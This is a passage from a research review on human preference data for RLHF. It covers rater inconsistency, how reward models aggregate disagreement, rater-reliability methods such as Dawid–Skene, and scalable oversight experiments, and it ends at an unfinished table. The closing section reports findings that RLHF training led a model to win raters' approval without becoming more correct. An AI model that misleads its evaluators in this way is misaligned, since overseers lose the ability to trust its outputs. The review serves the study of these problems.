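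A more direct test is to make the instruction more specific and see whether agreement rises. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was apparently about how to combine the two.

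Raters can also misread the user. Zhang and colleagues traced about a fifth of the conflicts they examined to vague requests, such as one asking a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the chatbot introduced itself as a reliable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its contractors might misjudge what users wanted because they had not written the requests.

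It can be hard to tell whether raters disagree because they interpret a term differently or because they hold different values. Suppose one rater thinks a helpful assistant does what the user asks, and another thinks it also protects the user from harm. A written definition of "helpful" would make their votes agree, but one of them would have to set her view aside. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if clearer guidelines or corrected mistakes would remove it, and as signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs. By that rule, the disagreement between these two raters is both. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly warns that the sources of disagreement interact, because people from different groups may resolve the same ambiguity in different ways.

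### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on political opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same survey questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, later researchers attributed such answers to a wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that adding a "don't know" option changed the results greatly.

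A constructed preference falls between a non-attitude and a settled opinion. The person cares about some features of the options but has no ready verdict, and forms one from whatever stands out at the time. For example, people choose differently between treatments when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% death rate. They may also pick A over B and then give B the higher score. One can test for a constructed preference by changing the wording or order of a question, while keeping its substance, to see whether the answer changes. With a non-attitude, answers should vary from one occasion to the next even when the wording stays the same.

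Indifference complicates that test. A rater may be certain that two answers are equally good, but if she has to choose one, her choices will vary just as they would if she had no opinion. Offering a tie and a separate "cannot judge" option would distinguish these cases. Some RLHF projects already remove the weakest judgements, though this also discards real but slight preferences. Anthropic, for example, kept a comparison in its 2022 dataset only if the worker expressed more than the weakest preference available.

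### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked with chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers found pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

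The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt, and someone may reasonably score two different replies differently. The rate is 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of PRISM pairs.

The researchers then hand-sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were all identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of measurement such as careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

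The researchers labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, but this is almost true by definition, since they used that label where they could think of no plausible basis for a preference. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time a rater's two harm scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. Four other pairs differed in substance, for example in how graphic a description of cruelty the user wanted. In 7.9% of those ratings, the rater scored the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points.

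The researchers claim that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by about 13 points. For this result, they used a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or rephrased questions. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

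Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed label when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The appendix does not explain how these counts yield 18.6%, or give the number of labels that would have changed with a randomly chosen half.

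The measure is also questionable because prompts on the same theme can deserve different scores. A rater who scores a question about avoiding self-injury differently from a request for methods will have a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt on the subject 100. Dropping "inconsistent" raters may therefore remove some of the more discerning ones, which could partly explain why the remaining raters are stricter.

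The researchers fitted a statistical model of the ratio to data from 97 raters, using race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, use of social media and several psychological scores, and no trait had a clear effect. The variance between themes was about 4.5 times the variance between raters. Developers could not screen out inconsistent raters by background, and might do better to look for topics on which most people are inconsistent. Reliability scores for individual raters address only the differences between raters, which are the smaller source of variation.

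### Whether unstable choices still count as preferences

An unstable choice can still be informative. If someone picks answer A over B 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a reward gap of 1.1. Most choices might be like this, in which case the model already allows for the variation and a developer needs only enough data to average it out.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they reply that the model cannot distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, where no preference lies behind the variation. It also cannot distinguish a weak preference from variation that depends on wording or order, which a reward model should not learn. Developers would still need to tell these cases apart if they used more elaborate noise models, with separate settings for each rater or item, because they should exclude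 some responses and collect others again with a better question.

The answer is stronger for wording effects than for non-attitudes. People without an opinion who choose at random add only random error, but if they all rely on the same cue, such as length, their errors are shared. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out unstable responses would improve a reward model. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job, so measuring how common such responses are would be cheap.

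### Changes in a rater's state

Working conditions may also shift a rater's judgement in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who spend long periods under stress, or reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, their votes would partly reflect their own state. Repeating a question under the same conditions might not reveal this bias, because a rater under constant strain may give the same answer each time.

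As with other shared errors, more raters would not help. If strain affects a fraction *f* of judgements and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer in those judgements by *δ*, the overall chance rises by *f* × *δ*. If *f* is 20% and *δ* is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which the reward model learns as a reward gap of about 0.12. Training can enlarge the effect of this gap. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model (0.1 in their formula), the odds of the comforting answer would rise by a factor of about 3.3.

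These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a way to look for the effect, but they do not measure it. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say that direct evidence from preference rating is limited.

Their most direct prediction is that the more distressing material raters see, the more they prefer answers that offer validation. Testing this requires companies' records of who rated what, when and after which other tasks. Outsiders could instead examine finished models. The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user and how soon it moves on to advice. A general policy of friendliness should make all the answers warmer, whereas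 rater strain should mainly change those about distress.

A company could produce the same pattern on purpose by training its model to be gentle with upset users. The planned pilot is also limited because it would test three versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose preference training relied on ratings from GPT-4o, another AI model. The pilot could show that the measurements work, but linking them to human strain would require rater records or a controlled experiment comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions.

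## What one reward model learns from a mixed group of raters

In most RLHF projects, developers fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the raters' labels. How much careless raters distort that model depends on how they choose labels when they don't judge the responses.

Suppose 70% of raters are careful and pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If the other 30% choose at random, the better answer wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of comparisons. A reward model trained only on the careful raters would learn a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 between the two answers' scores. The mixed group reduces that gap to ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90, but the better answer still scores higher, as it does with other random errors.

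Suppose the 30% pick the longer answer 90% of the time, and the longer answer is worse. Support for the better answer falls to 59%, which is still a majority. But on a closer pair, where only 60% of careful raters pick the better answer, support falls to 45% and the reward model learns the wrong order. This happens whenever fewer than about 67% of careful raters pick the better answer.

| Careful raters who pick the better answer | All raters, if the rest toss coins | All raters, if the rest favour a longer, worse answer |
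|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 66% |
| 80% | 71% | 59% |
| 70% | 64% | 52% |
| 60% | 57% | 45% |

When two answers are equally good, raters prefer the longer one 62% of the time, so the reward model learns a bonus of about 0.49 for length. Adding more raters of the same kind would not remove this error, because they share it.

Raters who choose at random also do some harm, because they shrink the reward gap between better and worse answers, and a smaller gap has less effect against the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1, ideal training would multiply the model's original odds of giving the better answer by 4.0 for a gap of 1.39, but only by 2.4 for a gap of 0.90.

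The distortion is also uneven. Take three answers, A, B and C, where careful raters see a gap of 1.39 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. With coin tossers in the group, A beats B 71% of the time, B beats C 71% of the time, and A beats C 81% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that fits the first two figures has to predict 86% for the third. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that no single Bradley–Terry model can represent a mixture of different Bradley–Terry raters, so the trained model has to be a compromise.

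### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that the fitted rewards compromise between raters by ranking answers according to their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below them.

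The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, no small change to the reward of answer *a* can improve the fit any further. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side adds up the win rates the model predicts for *a*, and the right side adds up *a*'s actual win rates. The model can be wrong about individual pairings, as in the example with A, B and C, but it must get each answer's average right. A higher reward means a higher predicted average, so the answers that win most often get the highest rewards.

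The theorem assumes unlimited data, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures that a best fit always exists. A real reward model gives similar texts similar scores, so it follows the Borda count only approximately.

A Borda count records how often people choose an answer but little about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 points of reward, and 40% prefer B by 10 points. Averaged over all raters, B is ahead by 2.8 points. If people always pick the answer they prefer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher learned reward. The result would be the same if the minority preferred B by 100 points.

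Raters who waver over close choices reveal a little more about how strong their preferences are. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority pick A 88% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A wins only 53% of comparisons. If the majority preferred A by just 1 point, B would win 56%. But the probability of picking B can't exceed 100%, so very strong preferences look the same as fairly strong ones.

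Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but badly harms the students who need the money.

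Average benefit is not obviously the right target either. It gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which the researchers say could be dangerous, and it requires putting different people's points on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average from anonymous comparisons, however many it has, because populations with different averages can produce identical votes. The reward model's ranking does match the ranking by average when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, but a taste for length does not affect every answer in the same way.

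The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three answers and two equally common types of user, in which raising the third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. More data would not remove this dependence. Their analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they say similar conclusions apply to RLHF.

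In another of their examples, one group wants long summaries, an equally large group wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, though they win only 50.3% of their comparisons against each alternative.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the votes.

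They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they trained on one kind of label at a time, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for one kind and 77% for the other. When they combined the two kinds without marking which was which, the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected that the labels followed different criteria.

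The range of scores also made it possible to judge responses cautiously, by the low end of their range. The researchers tested this on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

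This rule makes sense where one group's objection should count heavily, as with safety. On a question of taste, it would favour bland answers that nobody minds. It also cannot show whether raters disagree because some are careless or because they want different things.

### A separate rationality parameter for each rater

To treat raters differently, a developer has to record who gave each label. The simplest model then adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

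$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here *β* is the rater's rationality parameter. A coin tosser has a *β* of 0, and someone with a very high *β* almost always picks the better answer. All raters still share the same rewards *r*. In the opening example, a model that gave careful raters a *β* of 1 and coin tossers a *β* of 0 would recover the full gap of 1.39, because the coin tossers' votes would no longer affect the estimate.

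Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, show how to estimate *β* from a pair whose better item is known. If a rater picks the worse item with probability *q*, then ln(1/*q* − 1) equals *β* times the reward gap. This value is 2.20 for a rater who is wrong 10% of the time and 0.85 for one who is wrong 30% of the time, so the first rater's *β* is about 2.6 times as high. Comparing raters this way doesn't require knowing the size of the gap, as long as they all judge the same pair. In simulations with two raters whose true *β* values were 0.01 and 1, the typical error was about 0.25, so the estimates could tell the raters apart but were not very precise.

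The accuracy of raters who follow length depends on how often the longer answer is better. If it is better half of the time, they are right on 50% of pairs, so they seem to choose at random and the model correctly gives them no weight. If it is better 70% of the time, they are right on 66% of pairs, so they seem reasonably good and keep much of their influence, even on pairs where the longer answer is worse.

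### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Often no pair with a known answer is available. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with medical records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their solution was to estimate the answers and the observers' error rates together. In the simple version that Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse, each question has two possible answers and each rater has one accuracy, *p*. The algorithm can run as follows:

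1. Take the majority vote on each question as its provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of questions on which they agree with the provisional answers.
3. Work out each answer again, giving every vote a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The total determines the probability that the answer is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, using the probabilities from step 3 so that agreement with a doubtful answer counts only in part.

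A rater with an estimated accuracy of 90% gets a weight of 2.20, and one at 60% gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five raters like the second. A rater at 50% gets a weight of zero. At 30% the weight is −0.85, so the rater's vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

Suppose seven raters answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Three are careful and right 90% of the time, and four toss coins.

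| Round | Estimated accuracy of careful raters | Estimated accuracy of coin tossers | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | – | 86% |
| 1 | 84% | 60% | 97% |
| 2 | 89% | 52% | 97% |

The first estimate of the coin tossers' accuracy is too high because their own votes help decide the majority. But the careful raters agree with the majority more often, and that difference is enough to start the process. By the second round, the estimates are close to the true values of 90% for the careful raters and 50% for the coin tossers.

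Gao and Zhou show how much better Dawid–Skene can do than majority voting when a few raters are experts who are always right and the rest guess. In a large group, majority voting does no better than guessing if the number of experts is well below the square root of the group's size, for example far fewer than 100 among 10,000 raters. The Dawid–Skene error rate still falls exponentially as the number of experts grows, provided there are enough questions.

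Dawid and Skene's full method gives each rater separate error rates for each true answer, so it can represent someone who sees the difference between two answers but too often calls a tie. Modelling these error patterns can matter more than knowing each rater's overall accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators of varying skill. With five experts, seven mediocre annotators and three labels per item, majority voting was right 85.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. A simpler vote weighted by reliability did no better than majority voting. Dawid–Skene's lead over majority voting grew to 8.7–10.8 percentage points in another version, where two annotators were adversarial and the annotators missed true matches more often than they reported false ones. Simulated annotators make their mistakes independently,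 as the algorithm assumes, so real groups may gain less.

### Choosing whom to ask

Estimates of reliability can also guide which rater gets the next question. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the learning system must be given each teacher's rationality in advance. Freedman and colleagues extend the idea with active teacher selection, in which the system decides at every step whether to act on what it has learned or pay for another judgement, and from which teacher. It assigns a probability to each possible set of rewards and simulates future steps to estimate which choice is likely to turn out best.

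A less accurate rater is sometimes more useful to ask than a more accurate one. Suppose A is known to be better than B, but the gap could be 1 point or 3. A near-perfect rater picks A almost every time whichever gap is right. A rater with a *β* of 0.5 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% if it is 3, so the system can estimate the gap from the noisier rater's repeated answers.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem in which a system recommends one of three conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. Over 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, active selection earned more reward than the baselines and learned the relevance scores more accurately. But the main baselines relied on a professor with a *β* of 0.01, who would pick the better kind of paper less than 52% of the time even at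 the widest gap in the researchers' worked example, so almost any sensible choice of professor would do better. A fairer comparison is with a version of their system that chose when to ask but was given a random professor. That version usually failed to find the best conference, so choosing the professor did help.

The problem had only three kinds of paper and a short list of possible scores. A language model's reward function is far too large for the same calculations, and the study leaves approximations to future work. It also assumes that all teachers want the same thing. If estimates of rationality are biased against people of a certain background or education, the system will ask those people less often and so have fewer chances to correct the estimates.

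### Tests on human preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues applied Dawid–Skene to language model training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). Their main dataset was MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs of answers and 227 raters. They reduced each judgement of helpfulness to a vote for one answer, a vote for the other or a tie, and then estimated the true preference for each pair and each rater's error rates. They dropped the pairs that came out as ties, and in training they gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed.

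A rater's reliability score is the probability that they report the estimated true preference, averaged over the three possibilities. The mean score on MultiPref was 0.646, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those who scored below 0.4 had judged very few pairs, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability.

The researchers trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three training methods and two datasets. They used two automatic benchmarks to compare the results with training on simple pooled votes. Of 36 scores, 32 improved, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. For example, when the models were trained with DPO on the MultiPref dataset, Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while Qwen's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest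 gains came with a training method that had performed badly on the pooled votes.

It is less clear that the gains came from knowing which raters were reliable. The algorithm classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple pooling, so the new models trained on fewer, clearer pairs, which could explain the gains. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing labels that raters had marked as guesses or low in confidence. That helped less than their method did, but it removed only 4% of labels. A better control would drop as many pairs as the algorithm did, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

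Results on the second dataset, HelpSteer2, raise the same doubt. The dataset does not record who gave each label, so the researchers treated a label's position in the list as if it identified a rater. The method still improved most scores. The researchers take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences in how people rated, and they show that scoring patterns varied by position. But much of the benefit could equally come from removing contested pairs, which doesn't require knowing anything about individual raters.

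Raters also differ in how they use a scale. One person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80, even if they agree about which answer is better. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater that converts the shared reward model's score into the rating that person would give. The line's slope reflects how widely the rater spreads their scores, and its offset reflects how generous they are.

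A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each rater's estimate towards the group average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where *τ*² is how much raters truly vary and *V*ⱼ is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average. As a rater gives more scores, *V*ⱼ falls and their own estimate counts for more.

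On the ratings of 1,394 people in PRISM, this method reduced the typical error in predicting a person's score from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, or by 8.58%. Correcting the offset alone reduced it by 7.46%, so most of the improvement came from accounting for how generous or strict each rater was. The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of people.

These corrections cannot fix a wrong ranking, because they keep all answers in the same order as long as a rater's slope is positive. Raj found that the corrected and uncorrected models both picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time. On MultiPref, where people compare answers instead of scoring them from 0 to 100, the error fell by only 0.47%. The method is useful where the size of a score matters, for example when a developer adds up ratings from different people, but it would not undo the reversal caused by raters who favour length.

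### When the majority is wrong

Dawid–Skene has no answer key, so it can estimate raters' competence only from their agreement with each other. It assumes that, given the true answer to a question, raters make mistakes independently. If so, raters who often agree are probably right. But when many raters share a misconception, they also agree, and the algorithm counts their agreement as skill.

Suppose nine people judge medical answers. Three are careful pharmacists who are right 95% of the time on every question. Six are laypeople who are right 90% of the time on most questions but only 10% of the time on the fifth of questions where a common belief is false. The laypeople's true accuracy is 74%. Starting from the majority vote, Dawid–Skene would settle on these estimates:

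| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 95% | about 78% |
| Laypeople | 74% | about 90% |

The algorithm would therefore give each layperson more weight than each pharmacist. On the misleading questions, a simple majority would be right about 10% of the time, because the pharmacists need only two laypeople to vote with them for a majority. The weighted vote would be right less than 2% of the time. If misleading questions made up well over half the list, the pharmacists' estimated accuracy would fall below 50%, and the algorithm would treat their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

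This failure is built into the method because the votes fit a set of answers and its exact opposite, with each rater's accuracy *p* changed to 1 − *p*, equally well. Gao and Zhou choose between the two by assuming that raters are right more than half of the time on average. That assumption is usually safe for ordinary labelling, but not for questions that most people get wrong.

Agreement among raters can mislead even when nobody holds a false belief. In an example that Gao and Zhou credit to Nihar Shah, half of the raters are 80% accurate on a common type of question and guess on a rare type, while the other half have the opposite skills. Dawid–Skene estimates the raters' accuracy almost entirely from the common questions, so it gives nearly all the weight to people who guess on the rare ones. With 10,000 questions, 100 of them rare, a simple majority vote of a large group would get almost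 all of them right. In a large enough problem of this kind, Dawid–Skene has at least a 30% chance of making errors equivalent to an eighth of the rare questions. Estimating each rater's accuracy separately for each type might help, but Gao and Zhou had no guarantee for a method that must also discover who is expert in what.

Weighting raters by reliability can also mistake differences of value for unreliability. Huang and colleagues assume that every pair has one true preference, although they describe it as a statistical summary, not the only correct answer. In the Pell Grant example, their algorithm would class low-income students as unreliable because they keep disagreeing with a consistent majority. A pooled reward model at least counts their votes as opposition and learns a smaller gap, but reliability weighting could reduce even that influence. Raj's method carries a milder version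 of this risk because it moves people with few ratings furthest towards the average. He recommends checking its effect on minority raters.

A median also follows the majority when the majority is wrong. Paying for truthful effort would not improve the laypeople's ratings in the medical example, because they are already doing their best.

Evidence that does not come from the votes would help, such as the trusted answers that Hossain and colleagues recommend for checking AI panels. On a few dozen of the misleading questions, the pharmacists would get about 95% right and the laypeople about 10%. On ordinary questions the pharmacists would get 95% right and the laypeople 90%, a difference that is hard to detect in a small sample. A developer could also compare the estimated reliability of people with and without relevant qualifications. This check would take little extra work with MultiPref,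 which has labels from both ordinary annotators and domain experts, and lower reliability estimates for the experts would be a reason to distrust the weights.

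## Supervisors who cannot check the answer

Comparing the laypeople's judgments in the last example with a few trusted medical answers would show that they are unreliable, but would not make them better judges of the next question. People who lack the knowledge to check an answer have to judge it by its other qualities. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbots' answers often gave more credit for length, apparent effort and the number of references than for accuracy, and some had not understood the answers they scored.

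To test whether a scalable oversight method gives enough help to supervisors who cannot check the answer themselves, researchers need questions that those supervisors cannot answer but someone else can.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is an experimental design that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses an AI model that falls between two groups of people, knowing more about the task than the non-experts but less than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then check whether the non-experts succeeded. If not, the researchers change the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time, because nobody could check the answers of a model that outperformed every expert.

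Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. To simplify the design, they limited participants to chatting with the model, an Anthropic assistant, and replaced live experts with multiple-choice questions that had an answer key. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many specialist subjects. The other came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

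| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, though not as well as experts. But each column is based on four people answering 100 questions in each condition. The researchers removed a fifth person from each group for scoring too well without help (84% and 89%), because the design calls for non-experts. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do in real use. Access to the model raised people's confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. Even when the group's vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

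### Deferring to the model

Participants said they cross-examined the model. They asked for specific facts first, posed each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the chat to see if the model would contradict itself.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on MMLU. Participants averaged 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not, and they did best when they asked the model nothing. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where the strategy would have been little use because participants had not read the stories.

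The transcripts are not proof, since hard questions may take longer to discuss. But a rough calculation shows that deference could account for the whole gain on MMLU. With four options per question, people who score 57% alone could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. Without special prompting, the model was also right 57% of the time. If people accept that model's answer whenever they don't know the answer themselves, they should score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 76%. They scored 75%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, but people scored 77%, so they probably did more than defer on that test.

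This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions. A model that is right 57% of the time, on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, makes 43 errors, and the person catches about 18. A better model might get all 43 of the familiar questions right and 90% of the others. It makes about six errors, and the person catches none, so the pair's accuracy of 94%, up from 76%, is entirely the model's.

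This person approves right and wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions equally often. In Rad and colleagues' theory, this means *J* is zero, so training on those verdicts would not make the answers any more accurate.

### Chatting with a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment in which this strategy would be hard to use. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants guessed, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting.

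| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both options | 73% |

People who only chatted did significantly worse than they would have by accepting every answer the model gave. Those who read both arguments did about as well as the model. The study did not establish that the arguments improved accuracy overall. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that the arguments seemed to help on questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

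Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, the person noticed the model contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions does not help when a model is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

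### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two biases could make people accept a model's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. The schoolteacher in the ibuprofen example would show automation bias if she accepted an AI's verdict because it came from an AI. She would show confirmation bias if she then looked the drugs up, noticed a page saying ibuprofen is safe for most adults, and skimmed past the one about warfarin.

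The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people time to look things up. They hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers:

1. stated how likely they thought each option was
2. read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were right most of the time but not always
3. stated their confidence again
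4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate

Half of the freelancers also saw six questions that GPT-4 had suggested they look into, to help them check its answer.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After 20 minutes of research, the freelancers were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, no better than if they had accepted every answer. On average, they were also more confident in GPT-4's answers than before the research, including the wrong ones. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the second wave of participants, did not prevent this.

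A search that finds nothing wrong with an answer is a reason to be somewhat more confident in it. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and a search exposes 30% of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. Confidence should rise from 75% to 81% after a search that finds no problem. But it should drop to zero after a search that finds one, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 57%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they treated a weak search as a strong one. One of them wrote about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

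Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign anyone to research the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so misleading or incomprehensible sources may explain part of it. They separately recruited ten people to work without AI, who averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer did harm, but it is striking that people who could reach 73% by themselves did no better with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time.

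The researchers tested two simple methods on two-option questions, and they say finding no benefit is little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They add that multi-turn debates might do better and that expert judges might show less bias. The suggestions were also mediocre. Experts reviewed those for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

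### Whether training exploits what raters cannot check

In these experiments, nobody had trained the model to win the approval of the people judging it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure what such training does. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about QuALITY stories in three minutes each, and ten students with programming experience to judge programs in ten minutes each. After RLHF, people approved the model's output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was hardly more correct.

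| | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
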